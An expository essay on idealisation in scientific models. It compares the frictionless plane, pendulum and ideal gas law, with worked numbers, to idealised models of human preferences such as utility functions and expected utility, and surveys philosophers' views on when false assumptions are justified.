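# Idealisation in scientific models and in models of human preferences

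## What an idealised model is, and what it means to model a preference

A scientific model is a stand-in for some part of the world, called its target system, and is simple enough for people to reason about. The target system might be a planet's climate or a national economy. Many models are false on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists frictionless planes, point masses, fully rational agents and markets in perfect equilibrium among the well-known examples. Every real plane has some friction, and real people are often unsure what they want, change their minds and contradict themselves. This raises the question of whether a model of people may leave out their inconsistency, as a model in physics may leave out friction.

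Whether an assumption does harm depends largely on what the model is for. An assumption that is harmless in a forecast of how many umbrellas a shop will sell may be harmful when somebody uses the same model to decide what a particular customer wanted.

### One pendulum, described in several ways

A pendulum on a wall has a brass bob on a one-metre cord and swings ten degrees to either side. A physicist wants to know its period, the time it takes to swing across and back.

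She can leave things out. An account that gives the pendulum's length and its position at each moment, but leaves out that it is made of brass, is an abstraction. It is incomplete, but nothing in it is false. Some philosophers use the word more loosely, to include neglecting a factor that does make a difference. She can also describe the pendulum inexactly. "The period is about two seconds" is an approximation because it describes the actual pendulum on the wall, but slightly inaccurately.

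She can instead reason about an imaginary pendulum. Its bob has all its mass at one point, its cord weighs nothing and never stretches, and neither the pivot nor the air slows it down. Each of these assumptions is an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood about the pendulum on the wall that is true of the imaginary one. In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science Norton (2012) distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the target system, from an idealisation, which introduces a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

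It is often easy to turn an approximation into an idealisation. Norton's example is a body falling through thin air, whose speed after time t is gt − gkt²/2 + …, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance of the air. Early in the fall the first term is nearly right by itself, so "its speed is gt" is an approximation. If we add that gt is the exact speed of another body, falling in a vacuum, the approximation becomes an idealisation. But a formula may describe something well without there being a coherent ideal system that it describes exactly. An exponential curve ignores the fact that bacteria come in whole numbers, which matters less as a colony grows, so the curve fits more and more closely. Yet no infinitely large colony could obey the exponential law exactly, even in imagination, because the law would reduce to "infinity equals infinity". Similarly, an equation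 might fit a woman's shopping quite closely, but it would not follow that there is a perfectly consistent version of her whose tastes the equation records.

Even the imaginary pendulum is awkward to calculate with. The force that pulls the bob back towards the middle is proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle of the cord from the vertical, and the resulting equation has no simple solution. Physicists therefore add one more false assumption, that sin θ equals θ (measured in radians). The period then depends only on the length L of the cord and on gravity:

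T = 2π√(L/g)

For a cord of one metre this gives 2.006 seconds. Without the last assumption, the period for a ten-degree swing is 2.010 seconds. The error is just under 0.2 per cent, which is too small to notice with a stopwatch, but a clock built without correcting for it would lose nearly three minutes a day.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The human counterpart of the imaginary pendulum is a chooser with tidy preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as Ann's preference for tea over coffee. It differs from a liking, which concerns one thing at a time, and from the claim that tea is simply better. Mentalists and behaviourists have long disagreed about what kind of thing a preference is. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind, which a choice may or may not express,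 while behaviourists hold that it is only a pattern in the choices. The mentalists point out that people have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or equally 300, 20 and 1, because so far only the order of the numbers matters. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, but most decision theorists now use it to mean only a measure of preference.

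To make such numbers possible, and useful, modellers usually assume four things about the chooser.

Ann's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. She easily meets this condition when choosing between tea and coffee, but she may well not meet it when choosing from a menu. Once she knows that she wants the soup, she has no need to rank the other four dishes and may never do so. Sometimes a moment's reflection would reveal a ranking she already had. Sometimes she could arrive at more than one ranking, and sometimes no amount of thought would produce one. For instance, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. A model that assigns a number to every option treats all these cases alike.

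Transitivity means that if Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. Indifference may not carry over in this way. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee in a row, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a person who dislikes sweet coffee is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A cycle is a more serious violation. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. This "money pump" is the best-known argument that rational preferences are transitive, though it works only if she keeps paying however much she has already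 lost. Whether or not the argument succeeds, a cycle rules out a utility function, because the number for A would have to be greater than the number for B, the number for B greater than the number for C, and the number for C greater than the number for A.

The third assumption is context-independence, which means that circumstances the chooser considers irrelevant don't affect her choice. A diner meets this condition if she picks an apple from a bowl of apples, oranges and pears, and still picks it after someone takes the pears away. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which people violated the condition. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things,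 but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

Some apparent breaches of the assumption are not real ones. Erna, a dinner guest in the encyclopedia's article on preferences, declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it if there is an orange there too. She is being polite, and "taking the last piece of fruit" is a different outcome from "taking an apple", so she has not reversed her preference, even though an option she did not want changed her choice. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that if a theorist may always split one outcome into two in this way, any inconsistency can be removed and the assumption no longer excludes anything. The formal theory does not specify which differences it is reasonable to care about, so somebody has to judge.

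The last condition is stability, which is consistency over time. A man who has bought the same mustard for years because he likes it best has a stable preference, until he tires of it and comes to prefer another. Here too appearances can mislead, because people can change what they buy without changing what they ultimately want. Someone who gives up fluoride toothpaste because she no longer believes that fluoride prevents cavities has changed her belief, but she still wants healthy teeth.

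### Choosing under uncertainty

Most choices have uncertain results. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational chooser deals with this, ranks each act by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here A is an act, u₁ is the utility of its first possible outcome, p₁ is the probability of that outcome, and so on for all n outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Her utility is 10 for walking dry with her hands free, 5 for walking dry with an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

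If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it behind is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. When there is risk, the utilities must therefore show how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. Carrying the umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best in the first set, but only a third of the way up in the second. In principle, one can find out which set fits her by asking what chance of rain would make her indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it. That chance is one in two for the first set and two in three for the second. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, built their methods of measuring utility on choices between gambles like these.

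### Four jobs for a model of a chooser

The umbrella model can do at least four jobs, and they make different demands on it.

A model of a preference can predict a choice or explain it. A shopkeeper deciding how many umbrellas to order needs only the right number, and doesn't need to know what goes on in her customers' heads. Explaining a choice requires more than predicting it. If we say the walker took her umbrella because she minds getting wet and thought rain was likely, something like that dislike and that belief must really have led her to take it.

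A third use is to infer what the walker wants from what she does. Thoma traces a philosophical tradition, from Ramsey through Donald Davidson and David Lewis, that uses expected utility theory to infer people's beliefs and desires from their actions. Davidson thought this was possible only on the assumption that beliefs, desires and actions fit together in a roughly rational way. Treating the cord as weightless simplifies a calculation, whereas we need some assumption of rationality, or another assumption about how wants lead to actions, to conclude anything about the walker's wants.

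Finally, the model can be used to advise her, or as a standard for judging what she did. A model that fails to predict people's choices may still be a good standard, because people may choose badly. Thoma adds that a good standard can be a poor method for making choices. Someone who is bad at estimating utilities may come closer to the best choice by following a rule of thumb than by attempting the calculation.

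Behaviour provides a check on the first two jobs. The shopkeeper can count her sales. The explanation is harder to test, but an observer can see whether the walker leaves her umbrella at home when the forecast improves, as she should if the explanation is right. The third job is to work back from a visible action to something that nobody observes directly. Suppose the walker takes her umbrella on a doubtful morning. She may have the first set of utilities and believe that the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She may have the second set and believe that the chance is 70 per cent, which makes leaving the umbrella worth 3.8 and taking it worth 4. Or she may have weighed nothing and picked it up because it was hanging by the door. Her action fits all three possibilities. An observer could narrow them down by watching her on mornings with other forecasts, but only by already knowing something about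 her beliefs and how she turns beliefs and wants into actions.

Physicists also infer backwards, for example when they work out the strength of gravity from the period of a pendulum of known length. Using the simple formula on a swing of ten degrees gives 9.77 metres per second squared, where the right answer is 9.81. They can easily catch that error by making the swing smaller or timing a falling weight. The nearest equivalent check on a person's inferred wants is to ask her. Her answer can be treated as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, or as one more piece of behaviour, which is then as difficult to interpret as the rest. If an adviser takes the inferred utilities as the measure of what is good for her, any mistake in them also passes into the advice.

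### Three questions for any idealised model

Three questions apply equally to a frictionless plane and to a perfectly consistent shopper:

1. What is the model for?
2. How close is it to a more realistic description, in the respects that matter for that purpose?
3. Can anyone put a limit on the error, or remove it?

The philosophers Luo and Chua argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) that a model has to be close enough to something more realistic in the relevant respects, and that the model's purpose helps decide which respects are relevant and how close is enough. Their example is a stick figure, which is adequate for studying how a person's arms and legs swing in walking but useless for studying facial expressions. Norton makes a similar point with a clay brick, which is a fair substitute for a wooden block for learning how blocks stack but a bad one for learning whether they float.

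The pendulum model does very well on the third question. Mathematicians can write out the terms that the assumption sin θ = θ omits, beginning with one of size θ³/6, so they can calculate in advance how wrong it will be at any angle. Multiplying the simple period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing, gives a result within a hundredth of a millisecond of the exact figure for the imaginary pendulum. Luo and Chua count any such comparison with a more realistic model, or with measurements, as de-idealisation, and they stress that it does not require a complete and true description of the target.

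The assumption that each student has a single value for a mug predicts less well. The sellers' figure of $7.12 is more than twice the choosers' $3.12, so the experiment provides a measure of the predictive error. A more realistic model can reduce this error by giving losses more weight than gains, since the sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. But if the purpose is to find out what a mug is really worth to these students, the size of the error in either figure is unknown, because there is no correct valuation to compare them with. Infante and colleagues point out that the inconsistency does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

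## The frictionless plane: a distortion that can be measured and removed

Physicists know the strength of gravity very precisely, so in mechanics they can work out how much error a false assumption causes. Models of preferences can't be checked this way, because there is no correct price for a student's mug. The classic example from mechanics is the frictionless plane, which Galileo Galilei discussed in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue between Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, and Sagredo, an intelligent layman who has to be persuaded.

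### Galileo's ramp

Galileo held that a falling body gains equal amounts of speed in equal times. He proved that such a body covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so in twice the time it falls four times as far. The distances covered in successive equal intervals are therefore in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. A dropped stone moves too fast for him to have timed it, so he slowed the fall by rolling a ball down a slope.

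Salviati describes a wooden board about twelve cubits long, with a straight, polished groove cut in its edge and lined with smooth parchment. Galileo raised one end of the board by one or two cubits, a slope of roughly five to ten degrees, and rolled a hard, round bronze ball down the groove. To time each run, he let a thin jet of water flow from a large vessel into a glass and then weighed the water, taking twice the weight to mean twice the time. The ball covered a quarter of the groove in half the time it needed for the whole. Salviati reports that distance was also proportional to the square of the time for every other fraction they tried, on every slope, in a hundred repetitions.

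Some historians doubt this. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021), a polemical history, cites the judgement that such exact agreement in so many trials is "rather unlikely", and adds that Marin Mersenne, a contemporary, suspected Galileo had never done the experiment. But with his equipment, Galileo could have timed the ball to a tenth of a second if he repeated his runs and averaged them. For *Reconstructing Galileo's Inclined Plane Experiments* (2025), Schirripa Spagnolo, Satta and colleagues built a ramp with bells separated by 11, 33, 55 and 77 centimetres, and a sound recording showed the rolling ball ringing them at regular intervals. They also built a water clock. The water collected in ten seconds varied by 1.9 per cent between trials, equivalent to about a fifth of a second, but averaging fifty trials cut the uncertainty to 0.3 per cent.

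Whatever Galileo did with the ramp, he got the pattern of distances right but the strength of gravity badly wrong. According to *Galileo, Ignoramus*, his published figures imply an acceleration less than half the true one. The astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli noticed the discrepancy soon afterwards. His 1651 report, translated in *Doubting, Testing, and Confirming Galileo* (2012), describes dropping balls from the Asinelli tower in Bologna. They fell 15, 45, 75 and 105 feet in successive equal times, a ratio of exactly 1:3:5:7. But Riccioli rejected Galileo's statement that an iron ball takes five seconds to fall 100 cubits.

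### Arguing towards a case that never occurs

The theorems in the book are about frictionless planes, and Galileo had none to experiment on. Sagredo accepts the basic assumption, that a ball reaches the same speed down any slope of a given height, only if nothing resists the motion. Salviati supports it with a pendulum. A lead bullet on a thread swings down and rises on the other side almost to its starting height, and he blames the small shortfall on the air and the thread. If a nail catches the thread halfway, the bullet swings up a tighter arc but reaches the same height. Galileo then reasons that, without resistance, a ball rolling down one slope and up another would also regain its height, whatever the angle of the second slope. An upward slope slows the ball, a downward slope speeds it up, and a level plane does neither, so he concludes that "motion along a horizontal plane is perpetual".

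He argued in much the same way about air. He had no vacuum, so he compared falls through denser and thinner media. By his reckoning, ivory sinks about six cubits in water while lead sinks eleven, but in air a lead ball dropped from a tower of 200 cubits lands less than four inches ahead of an ebony one. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference, and he thought it highly probable that in a vacuum there would be none. The trend is real, but his numbers are again too good. For a heavy and a light iron ball falling 100 cubits he gives a gap of two inches, and *Galileo, Ignoramus* puts the real gap at more than twenty times that.

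In the part of *Two New Sciences* about projectiles, Simplicio complains that all this is false of actual cannonballs. The air slows them down, and a flat plane is not really level, because its ends are farther from the centre of the earth than its middle. Salviati admits everything, and then treats the two errors differently. The shape of the earth hardly matters, because no gun has a range of more than four miles and the centre of the earth is thousands of miles away. The effect of the air is larger, and it varies too much with the shape, weight and speed of the projectile for any exact law. He therefore proposes to prove the theorems for the case without resistance and apply them "with such limitations as experience will teach", while choosing projectiles that are dense and round. (Three centuries later the economist Milton Friedman used falling bodies to defend unrealistic assumptions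 in his own subject.)

Salviati also offers a test of how little the air matters, but the result he predicts is wrong. He says that if two equal pendulums are released, one from eighty degrees and the other from five, their counts will not differ by even a fraction of a swing after hundreds of swings. In fact, a swing of eighty degrees takes about 14 per cent longer than a small one, with or without air, so the counts diverge within the first ten or so. Galileo was testing one idealisation by relying on another, that all swings of a pendulum take the same time, and he seems not to have noticed that the second was an idealisation.

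### A ball that needs friction

The ball on Galileo's ramp rolled because friction at the point of contact made it spin. On a frictionless plane it would slide down without turning, so the two cases differ in the kind of motion as well as in the amount of friction.

The effect on its speed takes a few lines to work out, and a physics wiki at MIT gives the derivation. Let the ball have mass m and radius R, and let the slope make an angle θ with the horizontal. Gravity pulls the ball along the slope with a force mg sin θ, and friction F acts up the slope, so mg sin θ − F = ma, where a is the acceleration. The same friction sets the ball spinning. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, this requires F = (2/5)ma. Putting the two together gives

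a = (5/7) g sin θ

The ball accelerates at five sevenths of the frictionless rate because part of the energy of its fall goes into spin. Since this factor is constant, the acceleration is still steady, the distance still grows as the square of the time, and the times on different slopes are still in the ratios Galileo predicted. Every result he reported from the ramp is a ratio, so the factor cancels out.

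It does not cancel if the aim is to find g. Anyone who timed the ball and assumed that it was sliding freely would arrive at 7.0 metres per second squared instead of 9.81. (Rolling on a flat plane therefore accounts for only part of Galileo's own shortfall, since his figure was below 4.9. His defenders suppose that he simply picked round numbers.)

### A sliding block, forwards and backwards

A block that slides is easier to compare with the ideal, because friction only holds it back. Its acceleration down the slope is

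a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how strongly the two surfaces resist sliding. Setting μ to zero gives the frictionless plane, a = g sin θ. Suppose that the real coefficient is 0.05, which is quite slippery, and that somebody ignores it.

| Slope | Acceleration predicted without friction (m/s²) | Actual acceleration (m/s²) | g inferred by assuming no friction (m/s²) |
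|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4.905 | 4.480 | 8.96 |
| 5° | 0.855 | 0.366 | 4.20 |
| 2° | 0.342 | 0 | 0 |

At 30 degrees the predicted acceleration is about 9.5 per cent too high, which is good enough for many purposes. At five degrees it is more than double the real acceleration. At two degrees friction holds the block still, but the frictionless formula predicts that it will slide. The formula therefore gives the wrong answer to someone who only needs to know whether a parcel will stay on a tilted table.

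Galileo was lucky or wise to use a ball rather than a sliding block, since his gentlest slope was about five degrees. A block also accelerates steadily and would have obeyed the times-squared law on any one slope, but friction would have distorted his comparisons between slopes. Between five and 30 degrees, the acceleration of a frictionless block rises less than sixfold, while this block's rises about twelvefold.

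The last column of the table shows the reverse inference, in which an observer who does not know g estimates it by dividing the observed acceleration by sin θ, as would be correct without friction. The same false assumption now causes a larger error. An acceleration predicted without friction is wrong by at most 0.49 metres per second squared at any slope, but dividing by sin θ magnifies that error, twofold at 30 degrees and more than elevenfold at five. At two degrees the block does not move, so the observer infers that g is zero.

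The error is also harder to notice in this direction. Releasing the block is enough to reveal a bad prediction, but a single run down a single slope always yields some value of g, and nothing in that run contradicts it. The observer of the walker with the umbrella had the same problem, because one action fitted several sets of wants.

If friction is ignored, the run at 30 degrees gives g = 8.96 and the run at five degrees gives g = 4.20. Gravity cannot have both values, so something has been left out. An observer who suspects friction can include it in the equations for the two runs and solve for the two unknowns, which gives g = 9.81 and μ = 0.05. At two degrees the block stays put, which shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.035. This correction works only if the observer already has the right formula for friction, with one unknown coefficient that is the same on every slope.

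### Putting the complications back

The philosopher Ernan McMullin named this style of reasoning in "Galilean Idealization" (1985), which Bakshi summarises in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (2022). McMullin distinguishes construct idealisation, which simplifies the model (for example, by treating a planet as a point), from causal idealisation, which simplifies the situation itself. Galileo used causal idealisation when he polished his groove and lined it with parchment, and he took it further when he imagined a plane with no resistance. McMullin credits Galileo with the insight that we can understand causes that act together only by studying them one at a time and then combining them.

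McMullin's case for trusting such models rests on that last step. If a simplified model gets the real structure roughly right, restoring the neglected features should bring its predictions closer to the measurements. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Luo and Chua describe how Arnold Sommerfeld added it soon afterwards. The improved theory accounted for fine splittings in the lines of the hydrogen spectrum, and it reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved much more slowly than light. McMullin thought there would be no reason for such additions to work if the original model bore no resemblance to the atom.

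Bakshi calls one version of this argument "a cheap way out", and it does hold only if the corrections are not ad hoc, a condition McMullin himself sets. The correction for friction meets this condition. Adding one term, with the same coefficient on every slope, corrects all the predictions, and the coefficient can be measured separately by tilting the plane until a nudged block just keeps sliding. If the coefficient had to be chosen afresh for each slope, the added term would only record the model's errors.

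McMullin was arguing partly against Nancy Cartwright. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she maintained that the great explanatory laws of physics are false as descriptions of what happens, and strictly true only of the objects in physicists' models. No real block accelerates down a slope at exactly g sin θ, so her view raises the question of why we can learn anything about real blocks from a result about imaginary ones.

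Cartwright's own answer, in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), is that experiments like Galileo's reveal capacities, which are stable tendencies that a thing keeps from one situation to another. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, even though it fails to relieve some of them. Gravity pulls the block down the slope even when friction stops it from moving. Removing friction shows what gravity contributes by itself, but the result applies to rough planes only if gravity contributes the same amount there. In mechanics it does, because forces add. Cartwright points out that this is an empirical fact about forces, and that other causes may not combine in the same way. An economist who removes hurry and confusion from a choice to see what the chooser really prefers is assuming that preferences, like forces, contribute the same amount when other causes are present.

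The philosopher Ronald Laymon stated the requirement in terms of limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we may apply conclusions from the ideal case to real systems if their behaviour approaches the ideal behaviour as their conditions approach the ideal conditions. The block on the 30-degree plane meets this requirement. As polishing lowers the coefficient of friction from 0.05 to 0.02 and then to 0.01, the error in the frictionless prediction falls from 9.5 per cent to 3.6 and then to 1.8.

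The requirement is less reassuring on gentler slopes. At two degrees, polishing the plane to lower the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 0.04 makes no difference, because the block stays stuck until the coefficient is below 0.035. After that the inferred g climbs quickly, to 7.0 at a coefficient of 0.01 and 9.53 at 0.001. The block does eventually approach the ideal, but this doesn't help somebody who can polish only as far as 0.04.

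A rolling ball can mislead an experimenter even more. It rolls without slipping as long as the coefficient of friction is at least (2/7) tan θ, which is 0.025 on a slope of five degrees. An experimenter could polish the track until the coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.03, and the acceleration would stay at five sevenths of the frictionless value. He might reasonably conclude that friction no longer mattered. But if the coefficient fell below 0.025, the ball would begin to slip and its acceleration would start to rise towards g sin θ. Some systems also behave at the limit in a way they never do on the approach to it, and some philosophers think that idealisations of this sort cannot be removed at all.

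### Checking a model without a complete description

The formula for friction is also idealised. It treats μ as independent of the block's speed and leaves out air resistance. A physicist could correct for both, but the corrected formula would have its own simplifications. If an idealised model were justified only when every falsehood in it had been corrected, no model would ever have been justified.

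Several philosophers have concluded that the demand is misguided. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists usually build a model up from something simple and rarely start with a full description of the world and remove details, so there are no removals to reverse. Angela Potochnik goes further and calls idealisations "rampant and unchecked". In her view, some are permanent because they help scientists pick out the main causes of a phenomenon, and nobody aims to make them more accurate.

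Luo and Chua concede that nobody can restore everything a model leaves out, but they argue that models can still be checked. A model passes their test if it is close enough to a more realistic one for the purpose at hand, and the more realistic model may be idealised too. This seems right about the block. The friction formula is imperfect, but comparing the frictionless plane with it still shows on which slopes the simpler model is accurate enough. Luo and Chua add that a physicist who has made this comparison may keep using the simpler model, knowing when to stop relying on it.

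Intra-model de-idealisation, one of several kinds of check, compares models that differ only in the value of some quantity, as the frictionless plane differs from the rough one only in the coefficient of friction, μ. It is the most exact kind because it gives the size of the error, but it is often unavailable. Some assumptions are so entangled with others that nobody can adjust them separately. Others can be adjusted but don't lead smoothly to the ideal case. In cosmology, for instance, physicists can shrink the constant that curves empty space towards zero, but the energy they calculate jumps when the constant reaches zero.

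Inter-model de-idealisation means checking whether a feature of a simple model also appears in a different, more realistic kind of model. The earliest exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and each had a singularity, a place where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry was producing the singularity, but the equations were too hard to solve without that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved, without solving the equations or assuming perfect symmetry, that singularities form under much more general conditions. They defined a singularity differently, as a path through space and time that cannot be continued, so comparing their result with the earlier models involves a judgement that both definitions describe the same thing.

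Sometimes the more realistic model comes from another part of physics. The standard definition of a gravitational wave's energy falsely assumes that space is perfectly flat at an infinite distance from the source. Gomes and Rovelli (2024) argued that the relevant quantity barely changes if it is calculated at a large but finite distance, just as engineers treat a radio wave as simple once it is far enough from the aerial. Luo and Chua think this supports the idealised model to the extent that the likeness between the two kinds of wave is physical and not just mathematical, which they admit is open to debate.

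Measurement de-idealisation compares a model's predictions with observations over a long period, as the model is repeatedly refined. A single success matters less than whether the remaining errors shrink with each refinement and whether their pattern suggests what is missing. The first approximation from Newton's theory gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit slowly turns, and astronomers began to doubt the law of gravitation. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further and recovered the missing half. Bohr's model of the atom, by contrast, at first matched a measured constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, but later experiments produced discrepancies that no refinement could remove, and physicists were giving it up before they had a replacement.

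McMullin distrusted corrections whose only justification was that they worked. Luo and Chua reply with the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. In 1949 Freeman Dyson extended it with a method of calculation that nobody had proved sound, and he openly justified the method by its results. Those results kept agreeing with experiment to great accuracy, but physicists did not understand why the method worked until the 1970s. It would be odd to say they had no reason to trust it before then.

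The experimenter can identify friction on the ramp by how the error changes with slope. The block falls short of its ideal acceleration by 0.489 metres per second squared at five degrees and by 0.425 at 30. If the experimenter had merely overestimated g, the shortfall would have grown nearly sixfold between those slopes, so the cause must be something that, like friction, depends very little on steepness. The rolling ball's shortfall is always two sevenths of g sin θ, just as it would be if gravity were weaker, so as long as the ball doesn't slip, runs on different slopes can't distinguish the effect of rolling from that of weaker gravity. The experimenter has to take the ball off the ramp and drop it to tell them apart.

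## The ideal gas: distortions that are kept on purpose

A physicist who knows how much friction slows a block can still ignore friction where the error is small. Similarly, chemists and physicists have known since 1873 how to correct the ideal gas law, but they still teach and use it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this.

### Two false assumptions and their correction

The ideal gas law is

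PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of the gas, V the volume of its container, n the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), T the temperature in kelvin, and R a constant that is the same for every gas. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure, a relationship known as Boyle's law.

The equation itself does not mention molecules. As Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding*, the false assumptions belong to the molecular model from which physicists derive it. The molecules in that model take up no room and exert no forces on one another. The derivation starts from a sum over all the states the gas could be in, Z = Σ e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of a state and k is a constant. If the molecules ignore one another, the number of places open to each is proportional to V, whatever the others are doing. For N molecules Z is therefore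 proportional to V multiplied by itself N times, and the pressure follows from how Z changes with volume:

P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

This is the ideal gas law, because Nk equals nR. If the molecules interact, a much more complicated sum over all their positions at once replaces the power of V.

Johannes van der Waals restored both missing features with two constants that differ from gas to gas:

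(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b is the volume that a mole of molecules takes up, so V − nb is the space left for them to move in. The constant a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another. When a molecule is about to hit the wall, its neighbours pull it back and it strikes less hard, which lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 L²·atm/mol² and b is about 0.0427 L/mol.

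The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres for one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre bottle at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. Allowing for the size of the molecules raises this to 25.7 atmospheres, and allowing for their attraction then lowers it to 22.1. For the same gas in a 24.6-litre container, the corrected and uncorrected pressures differ by less than half a per cent.

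| Volume (litres) | Temperature (K) | Ideal gas law (atm) | Van der Waals (atm) | Error of the ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 300 | 1.001 | 0.996 | 0.4% too high |
| 10 | 300 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 1.0% too high |
| 1 | 300 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 11% too high |
| 1 | 600 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 2.9% too high |
| 1 | 1,000 | 82.1 | 82.1 | under 0.1% too low |

Setting a and b to zero in van der Waals's equation gives the ideal gas law, so Luo and Chua treat the two equations as a standard example of de-idealisation within one family of models. Comparing them shows that the ideal gas law is generally safe to use at low pressure and high temperature. At low pressure the molecules are rarely close together, and at high temperature they move too fast for their attraction to matter much.

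At 1,000 kelvin, in the last row of the table, the molecules in the one-litre bottle take up as much room as ever, but the error from ignoring their size almost exactly cancels the error from ignoring their attraction. Somebody who tested the simple law only at that temperature would conclude that both assumptions were harmless. At 2,000 kelvin, by van der Waals's equation, the law's result is wrong again, now 2.2 per cent too low.

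### Reasons to keep a law after correcting it

The philosopher Michael Weisberg argued in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) that scientists distort their models for different reasons, and that each reason needs its own justification. In Galilean idealisation, a scientist simplifies a problem because she cannot yet solve the full one. This justification is practical and lasts only until better mathematics or a faster computer arrives. In minimalist idealisation, she includes only the main causes of what she wants to explain. She has no reason to add the rest when computers improve, because her purpose is to show which causes matter. In multiple-models idealisation, she keeps several incompatible models of the same thing because no single model is accurate, general and simple at once.

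All three of Weisberg's kinds of idealisation occur in the study of gases. A student who uses PV = nRT because the algebra is easier is idealising in the Galilean way, and a physicist who uses it to explain Boyle's law is a minimalist. Engineers use the third kind when they keep several equations in use. Doyle and colleagues mention one that is popular for gases too hot to be liquefied, and another with eight constants fitted to measurements. They ask why anyone would keep devising such equations if each were only a step towards the most accurate one, which physicists already know how to derive. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg's scheme misdescribes ensemble modelling, one of the main ways scientists now use many models together.

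Michael Strevens gives the best-known defence of the minimalist's practice. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, he describes a false assumption as a way to mark what makes no difference to an explanation. For example, treating molecules as infinitely small removes all collisions between them. Boyle's law still follows, so collisions make no difference to its explanation.

How false an assumption is doesn't show whether it will harm a model. Each molecule in the air collides with others billions of times a second, so the assumption that molecules never collide is far from true, but it does no harm when the model is used to explain Boyle's law. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, adds that the same assumption would be a serious mistake in a model of how fast a gas spreads from an open container. Without collisions, the smell from a perfume bottle would cross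 a room in a fraction of a second.

However, a false assumption looks the same whether the modeller left out something irrelevant or something she had never heard of. What entitles us to read the missing forces as a mark of irrelevance is a more realistic calculation. The most general one is the virial expansion:

PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from interactions among groups of three, and so on. As the volume grows, every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law. Some philosophers conclude that real understanding comes from this derivation and that the simple law is a stopgap.

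Doyle and colleagues disagree. They concede that the expansion better explains why interactions stop mattering, but argue that the simple derivation shows more plainly, and with much less calculation, that they don't matter. False assumptions can also be useful even where they are far from true. Treating liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting atoms seems absurd, yet it correctly predicts that the liquid will enter a new state when it is cold enough. The predicted temperature is a little over 3 kelvin, and the real one is 2.17. Their case for keeping the simple derivation is good, but only the expansion shows how thin the gas has to be for interactions not to matter.

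Potochnik is more permissive than Strevens. Strevens lets a modeller falsify only what makes no difference, and in the one-litre bottle the attraction between molecules changes the pressure by several atmospheres. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, would still allow the ideal gas law to explain the pressure, provided the deviation is not too large. In her view, we understand something by grasping a causal pattern that it really follows and that bears on our question. Her example is a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The can roughly follows the ideal gas law, and the car follows the pattern of the greenhouse effect. Which pattern helps depends on whether we are asking why the can burst or why the car was hot.

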